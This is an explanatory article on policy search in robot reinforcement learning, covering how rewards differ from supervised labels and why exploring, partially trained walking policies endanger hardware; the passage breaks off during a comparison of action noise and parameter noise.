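# Policy search as partially supervised learning, and the safety of robots during training

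## How a robot learns a task from rewards

Policy search is a way for a robot to learn a task by trial and error. An engineer writes a controller whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers. The robot attempts the task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a reward, and a computer changes the numbers so that later attempts earn higher rewards. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works from numerical rewards. *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013) describes robots that learned to flip pancakes and throw darts in this way. Policy search is now a common way to make legged robots walk.

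In supervised learning, someone supplies the correct output for every example. A robot in policy search is only partially supervised, because it receives rewards that score its behavior but not the correct outputs. It has to learn what works by physically trying actions, some of which will be mistakes.

### What the robot senses and does

A legged robot may have to walk forward at a speed its operator sets. The state of the robot and the ground under it at any instant includes the angle and speed of each joint, the tilt of the body, the grip of the floor and the slack in a worn gear. The robot's computer never has the full state, only an observation, which is whatever the sensors deliver at that moment. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), a walking robot's observation consists of joint positions, velocities and torques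 together with inertial data (how fast the body is turning and accelerating), often with some measurement of the terrain ahead. Very different states can produce the same observation. For example, a joint sensor can give the same readings on ice and dry concrete until a foot slips.

An action is the command sent towards the motors. Walking controllers usually output a target position for each joint rather than a torque, and a simpler motor controller converts that target into torque or current. Frey and colleagues give rates of roughly 50 to 200 decisions a second for the walking controller and 200 to 1,000 for the motor controller.

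The policy is the rule a = π(o; θ) that turns an observation o into an action a, where θ is the list of adjustable parameters. Many policies instead give a probability π(a | o; θ) to each possible action, and the computer draws one at random according to these probabilities.

The number of parameters in a policy varies widely. Kohl and Stone (2004), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, started with an existing walk for Sony's Aibo robot dog and searched for the settings that made it fastest. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018), in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, cite a ball-handling policy with only four parameters that still took 672 trials to tune. The walking policies of the 2020s are neural networks with up to about ten million parameters, far fewer than a language model has but far too many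 to set by hand.

### Rollouts, rewards and the objective

A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting situation to an end. The walking robot starts on its feet, and the rollout ends when it falls, reaches the edge of the floor or runs out of time. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) ends a rollout in simulated training as soon as any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground.

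After each action the robot receives a reward, a single number that scores what has just happened. A simple example comes from Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, who trained a small humanoid to walk at a set speed:

r = exp(−100 · (v − v*)²)

Here v is the robot's speed in metres per second and v* is the target speed. A robot exactly on target earns a reward of 1. With a target of 0.15 metres per second, one of the speeds Hu and colleagues used, a robot that is 0.05 too slow earns about 0.78 and a robot standing still earns about 0.11. A robot has no speedometer, so they put theirs on a treadmill and read v off the belt.

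A simulator makes every quantity available, and designers working in simulation have tended to use many reward terms, often more than twenty. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten. The most important terms reward matching the commanded speed and turning rate. Another rewards every step on which the robot has not fallen, and penalties discourage leaning, crossed feet and jerky commands. None of these terms describes a gait, so the leg movements are left to the search.

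The return is the sum of the rewards in one rollout:

R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

where τ stands for the whole sequence of states and actions. Two rollouts of the same policy can have different returns, because the floor is uneven, the sensors are noisy and the policy itself may be random. Policy search therefore aims at the average. Its objective is the expected return

J(θ) = E[ R(τ) | θ ]

and the search is for the parameters θ that make J(θ) as large as possible.

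It helps to see where θ enters. Suppose for simplicity that the sensors reveal the full state s. The probability of a particular rollout is then a product:

P(τ | θ) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁; θ) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂; θ) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

The π factors are the policy, which the engineer knows exactly. The p factors are the physics of how this body moves on this floor after each command. Nobody has an exact formula for them, so nobody can calculate J(θ) from a formula either. The most direct way to estimate it, as Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe, is to run the same policy several times and average the returns. Each estimate takes several rollouts, and the search needs many estimates.

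Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ as much. In Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount of 1 − 1/T corresponds to looking about T steps ahead. Seo and colleagues found a discount of 0.97 helpful for simple walking, which corresponds to about 33 steps, or about two-thirds of a second at 50 decisions a second. The discount affects stability as well as speed of learning. Kober, Bagnell and Peters point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* that when later rewards are discounted too heavily, even the optimal controller can be unstable.

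### Learning from correct answers

Supervised learning starts from different material. In the definition that Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, give, the learner has N training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Each xᵢ is an input, drawn from some fixed distribution, and each yᵢ is the output that belongs to it, the label. For a program that reads printed characters, x is the image of a character and y says which character it is. The learner chooses a function h that predicts labels, and a loss L(y, h(x)) measures how far a prediction is from the label. For categories the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for quantities it is usually the squared error (y − h(x))². Training looks for the h with the smallest average loss on the examples,

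(1/N) · Σ L(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)),

usually with some penalty on complicated functions, and the hope is that h will also do well on new inputs from the same source.

To teach walking like this, someone would have to label sensor readings with the correct target for every joint. The humanoid that Hu and colleagues trained has 30 degrees of freedom and makes 50 decisions a second, so each second of walking would need 1,500 correct numbers. People can walk without knowing what these numbers are. But anyone can see whether the robot fell over, and a treadmill can measure how fast it went. Barto and Dietterich describe reinforcement learning as a method for problems like this, where examples of good behaviour are missing but a score for behaviour is available.

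### Why robotics took to policy search

Another way to find a good policy in reinforcement learning is to first estimate the value function, which is the return the learner can expect from each state onward. An extended version, Q(s, a), covers every possible action in every state. If Q is accurate, the learner can get a good policy by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. Policy search changes θ directly and does not need to learn the value of every state first.

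Much of the early research used the value-based approach, which suits problems small enough for a table to hold all the values. Robot tasks are too large for this. A 2013 survey by Kober and colleagues gives the example of an arm that bounces a ball on a racket. The positions and velocities of the arm's seven joints and of the ball in three dimensions come to 20 numbers. If each number is divided into ten levels, the table needs 10²⁰ entries for the states alone. The actions are also continuous, since each of the seven motor commands can take any value in a range. Finding the highest-valued action is therefore an optimisation problem in itself, which the robot would have to solve at every step.

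Engineers can replace the table with an approximation, but Kober and colleagues saw a danger specific to hardware. A small change in the policy can cause a large change in the estimated values, which can then cause a large change in the policy and make the robot move suddenly and violently. Policy search methods mostly take small steps away from the current policy. The drawback is that they settle on a gait that is better than similar gaits but may not be the best overall.

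Policies can also have far fewer parameters than value functions. In the standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the number of parameters in the value function grows with the square of the number of state variables, while the number in the policy grows only linearly. With 20 state variables, the value function has about 200 parameters and the policy has 20 per motor.

Policy search can also start from a sensible policy. Deisenroth and colleagues mention movement primitives, which are templates for a motion whose shape is set by a modest number of parameters. They also mention demonstrations. An expert performs the movement, supervised learning fits θ to the recorded states and actions, and policy search then improves the result. The ability to start this way may be policy search's most valuable property for safety, since a robot that begins close to a competent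 movement should make fewer terrible ones during training.

That argument dates from 2013, and part of it is now out of date. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most of the walking policies that Frey and colleagues review, is still policy search, but it learns value estimates alongside the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that updates computed from returns alone are very noisy, and that comparing the returns with a value estimate reduces the noise. Methods that learn both a policy and value estimates are called actor-critic methods.

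Seo and colleagues relied more on learned values. Their algorithms learn a Q function from stored experience, along with an explicit policy that chooses actions, so they don't have to search for the best one. They trained humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card, much faster than PPO. But Frey and colleagues wrote in 2026 that methods of this family had not yet proved effective for legged locomotion. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, since Seo and colleagues ran their policies on two types of real humanoid robot. It is fairer if "effective" means learning from little data, because the 15 minutes of training used thousands of simulated robots running in parallel.

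### One training loop on a physical robot

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a real four-legged robot called Minitaur from scratch on flat ground, without a simulator or a model of its mechanics.

The robot's on-board computer holds the latest policy, which is a neural network. At each control step, the computer reads the joint angles and the inertial sensor, passes them through the network and sends the desired positions to the motors. It records what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. A motion-capture system measures where the robot is, a program computes the reward from that, and the scored steps go into a store of experience. Meanwhile, a workstation draws random batches from the store, adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected return (plus a bonus for keeping the actions varied), and sends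 the new policy to the robot. When the robot falls or runs out of space, someone has to put it back before the next rollout begins.

The Minitaur learned a stable gait after about 400 rollouts, which took about two hours, or 18 seconds per rollout. It could also handle obstacles it hadn't encountered in training. Rollouts on a real robot can't be sped up, because the robot falls only as fast as gravity allows. Each rollout also wears the hardware a little.

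The same loop also runs in a simulator, where resets are instant and falls break nothing. Most walking policies now come from simulation, after the equivalent of thousands of hours of practice. Hardware training, which means learning from rollouts on the physical robot, remains rare for humanoids. Hu and colleagues give safety as one of the main reasons, because an exploring robot can act in unexpected and dangerous ways.

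Training becomes dangerous when the on-board computer sends the policy's output to real motors. The policy's parameters may be random in the first rollout, and by the two-hundredth they have been corrected many times but are still changing. Throughout, a partially trained policy controls the legs, and it may act badly in any situation it has not mastered. The phrase "partially trained policy" comes from *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search* (Zhang, Kahn and colleagues, 2015), which is about flying robots, where such a policy can damage the robot beyond repair by steering it into an obstacle.

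A person standing by can catch a robot or cut its power, but cannot inspect commands that arrive 50 or more times a second. The reward cannot prevent a fall either, because it comes after the action, when the robot is already falling. Practice in a simulator only delays the problem, because the policy will eventually walk on a floor that the simulator modeled incorrectly. Frey and colleagues still count the safety certification of walking policies among the open problems.

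Learning from rewards raises two questions. The first is what information a robot lacks when it receives scores instead of correct answers. The second is how much it can damage itself or hurt people nearby while it makes up for this by trial and error.

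## What a reward tells the learner, compared with a label

The treadmill reward that Hu and colleagues used is about 0.78 whether the robot walks 0.05 metres per second too slowly or too fast. From this reward, the learner can work out the size of the speed error, but not its direction or which of the robot's 30 joints should move differently. A label gives the correct target for each joint, so subtracting the robot's own targets from these gives 30 errors, each with a size and a sign.

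Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning by the feedback the learner receives. Evaluative feedback is only a score, while instructive feedback contains the right answer. Supervised training of a neural network also involves trial and error, but the network receives an error vector, computed from the right answer, that shows how each output should change.

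### Two nearly identical formulas

Both kinds of feedback can train the same policy π(a | s; θ). If a teacher supplies the correct action a* for state s, supervised learning changes the parameters in the direction

∇ log π(a* | s; θ)

where ∇, the gradient, is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter in θ. A small step in this direction makes a* more probable the next time the robot is in state s.

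Policy search has no a*. It uses the action a that the robot tried, and changes the parameters in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

where R is the return and b is a number called the baseline. If the return is above b, the tried action becomes more probable; if it is below, less probable. A single update of this kind can easily point the wrong way.

The average over many updates points the right way, as Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved. The argument takes a few lines. The expected return is a sum over all possible rollouts, J(θ) = Σ P(τ | θ) · R(τ). Changing θ changes how probable each rollout is and leaves its return alone, so ∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P(τ | θ) · R(τ). The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇P = P · ∇ log P, and therefore

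∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ | θ) · R(τ) · ∇ log P(τ | θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log P(τ | θ) ].

This is an average over rollouts, which a robot can estimate by performing some. P(τ | θ) is a product of policy factors and physics factors, so its logarithm is a sum. The physics terms do not contain θ and their slopes are zero. Only the policy terms remain:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

The baseline comes in for free. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1 whatever θ is, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own actions is Σ π · ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = 0. Subtracting a constant b from the return therefore changes the average by b times zero:

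∇J(θ) = E[ (R(τ) − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

Williams called algorithms of this form REINFORCE, and most policy gradient methods, including PPO, descend from it. The engineer doesn't need a formula for the floor, the motors or the worn gear, but the robot has to perform the rollouts.

For a joint target, the policy usually outputs a mean μ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to get the target a that the robot tries. The slope of log π with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². With a label a*, the update is (a* − μ)/σ², which pulls the mean towards the correct target. With a reward R and a baseline b, the update is (R − b)(a − μ)/σ², which pulls the mean towards a if R is above b and pushes it away from a if R is below b.

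### A robot with two actions

A simple example is a robot that can only push left or right. A single logit θ sets the probability of pushing right, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at zero, so p = 0.5. Pushing right earns a reward of 11 and pushing left earns 10. If π is the probability of the chosen action, the slope of log π with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.5 for a push to the right and −p = −0.5 for a push to the left. Increasing θ makes the better action, pushing right, more probable.

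| Feedback | Update after a push to the right | Update after a push to the left | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label ("right") | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward, no baseline | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Reward, baseline 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward, baseline 10.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Reward, baseline 12 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

With the label, the update is the same whichever push the robot tries. Rewards without a baseline make whichever push it tries more probable, because both pushes receive high rewards. The useful signal comes from the difference between 5.5 and 5, and the updates vary by about twenty times the size of that signal. The robot would need roughly 1,800 trials before the average update was two standard errors above zero.

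A baseline of 10.5 removes all of that noise. But 10.5 is the midpoint between the two payoffs, and an engineer who knew both could program the robot to push right. Williams describes a practical substitute, a running average of past rewards. Here the average settles near 10.5 while the robot pushes each way about equally often. It doesn't have to be exact, because any baseline between 10 and 11 makes every update raise the probability of pushing right. So the robot can learn a good baseline, but only by trying both actions.

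Leaving out the baseline can slow learning and also make the learner settle on the wrong action. If all rewards are positive and b is zero, the parameter makes a biased random walk, and Williams points out that it may end at the inferior action. A run of pushes to the left makes left more probable, so the robot tries right less often and collects less and less evidence of its mistake. Policies with a mean and a spread can fail in a similar way. In Williams's simulations without a baseline, the spread could shrink to zero before the mean had reached even a local maximum of the reward. A robot would then keep repeating one movement when a slightly different one would earn more.

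### Confident mistakes

Averaging over more trials removes the noise, but the reward update still differs from the label update. In the two-action example, the label gives an update of 1 − p, and the rewards give p(1 − p) on average, which is p times as much. At p = 0.5, the reward update is half the label update. If the policy chooses left 99% of the time, so that p = 0.01, the label gives an update of 0.99 and the rewards give an average of 0.0099. The reward update is a hundred times smaller because the robot tries the better action only once in a hundred pushes.

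Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, measured this effect on handwritten digit recognition, where both kinds of feedback are available. The network sees an image, samples a digit from its current probabilities, and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, but never sees the label. Osband used the hidden labels to calculate the exact direction each kind of learning would take without sampling noise. The label direction weights all images equally, while the reward direction weights each image by the probability that the network already gets it right. Drawing more guesses per image reduced the error towards the level reached with the exact reward gradient, but not below it.

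Osband then altered the update so that when the learner tries an improbable action, a failure counts for little and a success counts almost in full. This closed about half of the gap to supervised learning using only rewards, so part of the disadvantage comes from the usual formula rather than from the feedback. On 28 simulated control tasks, the altered update matched or beat the standard ones without separate tuning.

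*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) also sets up image classification with either labels or rewards. An image and its label determine the gradient completely, but with a reward the gradient also depends on which class the network sampled, and the paper traces the noise to this sampling.

### One return for hundreds of actions

The push robot receives a separate reward for each action. A walking humanoid that makes 50 decisions a second takes 500 actions in a ten-second rollout, and the formula above multiplies all 500 gradients by the same number, R − b. If the robot places a foot badly at action 430 and falls, the update also makes the 429 earlier actions less probable, including the good ones. Barto uses the term "temporal credit assignment" for the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame. Williams observed that the basic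 method handles this problem by spreading credit evenly over all past actions, and found it especially slow.

The two-action example shows how much noise this adds. Suppose the robot pushes left or right 500 times in a rollout, each time in a different situation with its own logit at zero. Each push still has a payoff of 11 or 10, but the robot receives only the total. With the ideal baseline of 500 × 10.5 = 5,250, the average update for each logit is 0.25, as before. But the other 499 pushes also change the total, which gives each update a standard deviation of √499/4, or about 5.6. The ideal baseline removed all the noise when there was only one push, but with 500 pushes each update is slightly noisier than the update from a single push with no baseline.

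One remedy uses the order of events. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the learner can weight each action by the later rewards alone. A stronger remedy is the learned value function V of an actor-critic method, which Barto calls an adaptive critic. In its simplest form, without discounting, the critic scores an action by

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the critic's prediction before the action, r is the reward and V(s′) is the prediction afterwards. If the critic predicted 80 before a step and predicts 30 after it because the robot is now tilting, and the step itself paid 1, then δ is −49. The blame falls on that step straight away, without waiting for the fall. In the example with 500 pushes, a perfect critic would bring every update back to exactly 0.25.

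However, the critic has to learn from the same rollouts, and its predictions are poor early in training. If the robot has never recovered from a tilt in those rollouts, the critic will score the start of a recovery as bad. Using a critic therefore replaces random errors, which cancel out over many rollouts, with systematic ones, which last until the critic improves.

### What the unseen scores cost

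Theorists have worked out the cost of seeing only one score in a simplified setting. Suppose a robot has K ready-made gaits and uses one of them in each of T rounds. In every round each gait has a loss between 0 and 1, and these losses can vary from round to round in any way that does not depend on the robot's choices. The regret is the total loss that the robot should expect, minus the total loss of the single gait that would have been best throughout. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, give the best rates that any learner can guarantee:

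- √(T ln K) if the learner sees the losses of all K gaits after each round
- √(KT) if it sees only the loss of the gait it used

For 100 gaits and 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, total regret is about 215 for the learner that sees every score and 1,000 for the learner that sees only one each round. To bring average regret down to 0.1 per round, the first learner needs about 460 rounds and the second needs all 10,000.

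A common way to handle missing scores is to divide each observed loss by the probability of observing it and record zero for the losses that weren't observed. *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) also uses this method. If the robot uses a gait once in 100 rounds and the gait's loss is always 0.5, the learner records 50 in that round and 0 in the other 99. The average is correct, but the individual entries vary widely, much like the updates of +5.5 and −5, and they vary more when there are more gaits to choose from.

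Better algorithms will not remove this disadvantage. Eldowa and colleagues report that the lower limit of √(KT) dates from the 1990s and that an algorithm matched it in 2009. More feedback does reduce the disadvantage. If the 100 gaits fall into ten families of ten, and using one reveals the losses of its whole family, their bound is about 575, again without constants.

Changing gaits may also add to the loss, for example if the robot has to stop first. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues count one unit of loss for each change. The rate stays the same for a learner that sees every score, but it rises to about K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), or roughly 2,150 in the example, for a learner that sees only one, because that learner can compare two gaits only by switching between them.

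These results cover a fixed set of options in a situation that the robot's earlier choices do not affect. A walking policy has a continuous range of actions, and each action changes the state in which the robot takes the next one, so the figures don't apply to walking. They are also worst-case guarantees, and the actual figures may be far lower on an easy problem. The unseen scores are still no less valuable in walking.

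*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two kinds of feedback for language models by counting bits. A supervised example provides information in proportion to its length, while each attempt in a policy gradient method provides the same amount, however long it is. In one experiment, 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems supplied about 320,000 bits, assuming one bit per attempt. Similarly, labels for a ten-second rollout of the humanoid would be 15,000 joint targets, while the return is one number. Using the reward at every step would still give only 500 numbers.

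*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues in response that counting bits ignores what the bits are about. A reward carries information only about success at the task, whereas most of the information in a text to be imitated is irrelevant to success. That would explain why language models sometimes improve sharply after only ten updates from rewards. The essay accepts that this works only if the model is already close to competent, and that the shortage of bits makes learning from scratch much harder. A robot whose parameters start at random is learning from scratch, which is a reason, besides safety, to start policy search from a demonstrated movement.

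### "Partially supervised"

In digit recognition, the phrase "partially supervised" has a fairly exact meaning. Suppose the network assigns equal probability to all ten digits and guesses one. The label would supply log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A reward of 1 reveals the label in full, but a reward of 0, which follows nine guesses in ten, only rules out one digit. On average the reward supplies 0.47 bits, about a seventh of what the label would. The push robot is worse off in one respect, because a payoff of 10 does not show whether a better action exists, whereas the digit network can treat 1 as the highest possible reward.

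"Partially supervised learning" is a description, not a standard term. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separate supervised learning, where the training signal is a correct answer, from unsupervised learning, where there is no signal, and reinforcement learning, where the signal is a reward. Theorists who study regret use the term "partial information", or "bandit feedback" when the learner sees only the score of the option it chose.

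In semi-supervised learning, some examples have labels and the rest have none, and the learner uses the unlabelled examples to get more out of the labelled ones. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to rewards in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*. They give the example of a self-driving car that receives rewards on closed courses but must keep learning on public roads, where it receives none. They add that even a reward is less directly informative than a label. Ordinary policy search differs from semi-supervised learning because the robot gets only a little supervision on every rollout, rather than full supervision on some examples and none on the rest.

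### Whether rewards can be turned into labels

Barto and Dietterich argue that rewards cannot in general be turned into labels, so policy search cannot be converted into supervised learning even though the two update formulas look very similar. Converting in the opposite direction is easy. They note that any supervised problem becomes a reward problem if the reward is the negative of the loss, although this only makes the problem harder. Osband's digit experiment is a conversion of this sort.

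Their main reason is that the two problems have different goals. Supervised learning tries to reproduce a function over a whole range of inputs, while reward learning tries to find the one action with the highest reward. A learner could use ordinary supervised learning to fit a function h to the rewards it has seen, and then choose the action with the highest h. But a more accurate h doesn't always lead to a better choice. In the two-action example, a function that predicts 10.6 for left and 10.4 for right is wrong by only 0.6 each time but picks the worse action, while one that predicts 0 for left and 1 for right is wrong by 10 each time but picks the better action. The learner also can't use its regret as a loss to minimise, because it can't calculate the regret without already knowing the best action.

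Sequences of actions add another difficulty, even with a perfect teacher. Barto and Dietterich describe a program that learns to steer by copying a good driver. The driver never lets the right wheels leave the road, so the examples don't show what to do when that happens. Eventually the copy makes a small mistake that puts the car in a state none of the examples cover, and the car may crash. In their example, a copy that is right 99.99% of the time and makes 50 decisions a second would still make a mistake every 200 seconds on average. A learner that gets rewards for its own driving does visit the edge of the road, and it can learn to keep away.

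Several methods nevertheless use the machinery of supervised learning. Return-weighted regression treats the robot's own actions as if they were labels and gives more weight to those that earned more. After a batch of rollouts, the learner fits the policy by maximising

Σ Rᵢ · log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

then collects a new batch with the new policy and repeats. In the two-action example, with many trials per batch, the first fit gives p = 11/21, or about 0.52. Each batch multiplies the odds of pushing right by 1.1, so the policy needs 49 batches to become 99% sure. Designers often use exponential weights, e^(R/β), instead. With β = 0.5 three batches are enough, but a few lucky rollouts can then dominate the fit.

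The fitting step is supervised learning, but the gradient of this sum at the policy that collected the data is R · ∇ log π, which is REINFORCE with a baseline of zero. The robot still has to try every action that serves as a "label". Osband's altered update beat methods that weight actions by their advantage (how far the result exceeded expectations) on digits, a sequence task and simulated control.

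The essay on language models similarly reports that models improve less from supervised training on their own successful attempts than from policy gradients. It attributes this to effort spent imitating irrelevant details of those attempts. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a single supervised step on fresh successes has the same average direction as a policy gradient step with no baseline. The gap more likely comes from other differences in the supervised version, such as ignoring failures or training on old data many times.

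Another method makes the return an input to the policy. The learner stores each state, the action taken there and the return that followed, then trains π(a | s, R) to predict the action from the state and the return. These labels are correct in the sense that the action did precede that return. To use the policy, the operator sets R to a high value. In the two-action example, setting R to 11 produces a push to the right.

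Return-conditioned policies can fail when returns depend on chance. Suppose that pushing right still gives a reward of 11, but pushing left now gives 20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, or 5 on average. Every recorded return of 20 followed a push to the left, so an operator who asks for 20 will get pushes to the left and an average return of 5. To choose a suitable target, the operator has to know which returns the robot can reliably achieve, which is close to knowing the reward for each action.

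Differentiable simulators supply the direction that a reward score leaves out. The treadmill reward is r = exp(−100 · (v − v*)²), and its slope with respect to speed is −200 · (v − v*) · r. That is about +7.8 when the robot is 0.05 too slow and −7.8 when it is 0.05 too fast, so the sign shows whether to speed up or slow down. The engineer can read this slope off the reward formula, but how the speed depends on the joint targets is unknown and is determined by the physics. If every calculation in a simulator has a derivative, a computer can work backwards from the reward, through the simulated physics, to find the reward's slope with respect to each parameter of the policy.

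The idea predates the simulators. Williams discussed earlier work that sent gradients backwards through a learned model, and showed that gradients can still pass through an action chosen at random. If the action is a = μ + σz, with z drawn from a fixed distribution, the derivative of a with respect to μ is 1. No similar method works in general for a choice between two separate actions, such as pushing left or right.

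A slope is closer to an error vector than a score is, but it is still not a label, because it shows only which small change would help. Slopes are also unreliable around foot contact. When a foot is a millimetre above the floor, the ground exerts no force on it, and lowering it slightly would not change that, so the slope is zero even though the force will rise sharply on contact. Guided policy search also depends on a model, but it uses the model to plan good actions and trains the policy on those actions as labels.

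Barto and Dietterich's claim still holds despite these replies, because it concerns a learner that has only rewards. Return-weighted regression still needs the robot's trials, return-conditioned policies need records that happen to contain good behaviour, and differentiable simulators need a model of the physics. Barto and Dietterich themselves conceded that modern methods can blur the distinction, and it may hardly matter to an engineer with a good simulator, but it matters more on hardware. If the simulator has the wrong friction, the slopes it calculates won't match the real floor. The robot can't get slopes from the real floor either, so to learn there it has to compare the results of movements it has actually made.

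## Why the learner must try actions it cannot yet predict

A robot that learns by comparing movements has to make the worse ones as well as the better ones. Barto and Dietterich treat this as a matter of logic. Someone looking for Adam Smith in a telephone directory can stop at the right entry, because the name identifies it. But a robot looking for the better of two gaits has to try both, because it can't tell which is better from one alone.

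Suppose a robot cannot tell whether it is on rubber or tile. Gait A has a return of 70 on both floors, while gait B has a return of 90 on rubber and 60 on tile. If the robot only uses A, it records 70 on either floor. Any rule for choosing a gait from these records will work the same way on both floors, so it will lead to a bad choice on one of them. The robot has to try B to find out which gait is better, and on tile that means using the worse gait.

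Outside knowledge can make the trial unnecessary. If 70 were known to be the highest possible return, the robot could choose A straight away. If an engineer had a reliable model of gait B on this floor, a computer could evaluate B without moving the robot. Without either kind of knowledge, the robot has to physically try the worse action.

The learner's actions also determine what data it gets, because it receives a reward only for actions it has taken. For example, a robot that never lifts its feet higher than three centimetres gets no data on the reward for lifting them five centimetres.

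Testing every action once would not be enough, because each change of policy leads the robot into new states. In the formula for P(τ | θ), a change in θ alters the probability of every state after the first. For example, if a robot always falls after two seconds under its current policy, it has no data about the third second. When an update improves the policy enough to keep the robot upright for longer, its commands in that third second are untested.

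### Blind variation

Barto and Dietterich use the term "blind variation" for taking actions whose results the learner cannot accurately deduce from what it knows. They stress that these actions don't have to be random. Choosing them can involve a great deal of knowledge, and can even follow a fixed rule with no randomness.

*Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (Sigaud and Stulp, 2018) describes methods at both extremes of how much earlier returns guide the next trial. In what the paper calls truly random search, the robot chooses parameters without using earlier returns. Bayesian optimisation uses all the earlier returns to estimate how the return depends on the parameters and how uncertain that estimate is in each region. It then picks the next trial by weighing the predicted return against the uncertainty. Bayesian optimisation needs few rollouts when the policy has few parameters,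 but it scales poorly to larger policies.

Even a carefully chosen action can be dangerous. Suppose the computer predicts a return of 80 for gait C, with a standard deviation of 1, and 75 for gait D, with a standard deviation of 10. A common kind of rule adds the standard deviation to the prediction, which gives 81 for C and 85 for D, so the robot tries D because its greater uncertainty outweighs its lower predicted return. If a return below 60 means a fall, and returns are normally distributed, the robot has about a 7% chance of falling with D and almost no chance with C.

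### Exploration and incompetence

Exploration is one source of danger during training. Another is that a partially trained policy can recommend a harmful action even when it is not exploring.

*SmoothRL* (Gao, Nong and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that was still incompetent at opening a box after training on 1,500 demonstrations. The task required inserting a blade about 1 mm wide into a seam of 2 to 3 mm. With the policy frozen for testing, the blade consistently went too far left and pierced the cardboard, and the robot opened the box in only 3 of 10 trials.

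To help separate the two sources, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained four simulated walking robots with and without exploration noise. They measured the average squared jump between successive commands as a proxy for wear. Without noise, this measure was still 39% to 54% of its value with ordinary noise, so removing the noise did not make training smooth. The figures separate the two sources only roughly, because walking requires changing commands and the two kinds of training produced different policies.

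The machines without noise also kept learning, with average returns from 68% to almost 100% of those with noise. Raffin and colleagues attribute this to a reward that gave partial credit for partial success. The updates themselves probably helped too. Each one changes the policy and so makes the robot try something new, which would be blind variation even without added randomness.

An engineer can reduce exploration by turning down the noise, but mistakes caused by an incompetent policy continue until the policy improves or something overrides it. Exploration and incompetence can also combine, as when a random command tips the robot into a state the policy cannot yet handle and the policy's next command makes it fall.

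### Noise in the actions or in the parameters

The simplest way to explore is to add fresh Gaussian noise to the policy's mean action μ for every command:

aₜ = μ(sₜ; θ) + εₜ, with a new εₜ at every step

The other main method changes the parameters once, at the start of a rollout, and keeps the change until the end:

aₜ = μ(sₜ; θ + ε), with one ε for the whole rollout

At 50 commands a second, each joint receives 30,000 commands in ten minutes of training. Gaussian noise is more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time, so about 81 of those commands will be that far from the intended one, or about one every seven seconds. If the noise is independent for each of a humanoid's 30 joints, at least one joint will receive such a command in about 2,300 of the 30,000 time steps.

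Suppose the noise on a joint has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so three standard deviations is 6 degrees. The table compares this noise with a parameter change that shifts the joint by a similar random amount for the whole of each ten-second rollout.

| | Fresh noise on every command | One shift held for a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Typical extra jump between commands | 2.8° | none |
| Typical average error over one second | 0.28° | 2° |
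| Expected number of errors above 6° in ten minutes | 81 | 0.16 |
| Duration of each error | 0.02 seconds | 10 seconds |

The first row shows why fresh noise shakes the joints. To follow a jump of 2.8 degrees in a fiftieth of a second, a joint would have to move at 140 degrees per second, and the next command then sends it somewhere else. The second row shows why the robot learns little from this shaking. Independent errors mostly cancel, and Deisenroth and colleagues note that the robot's mechanics filter out much of what remains.

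A held shift adds no shaking, and its average error over a second is about seven times as large, so its effect on the return is easier to see. But the robot keeps making the same mistake, and if the shift tilts the body slightly further with each step, the robot will fall over even though it moves smoothly.

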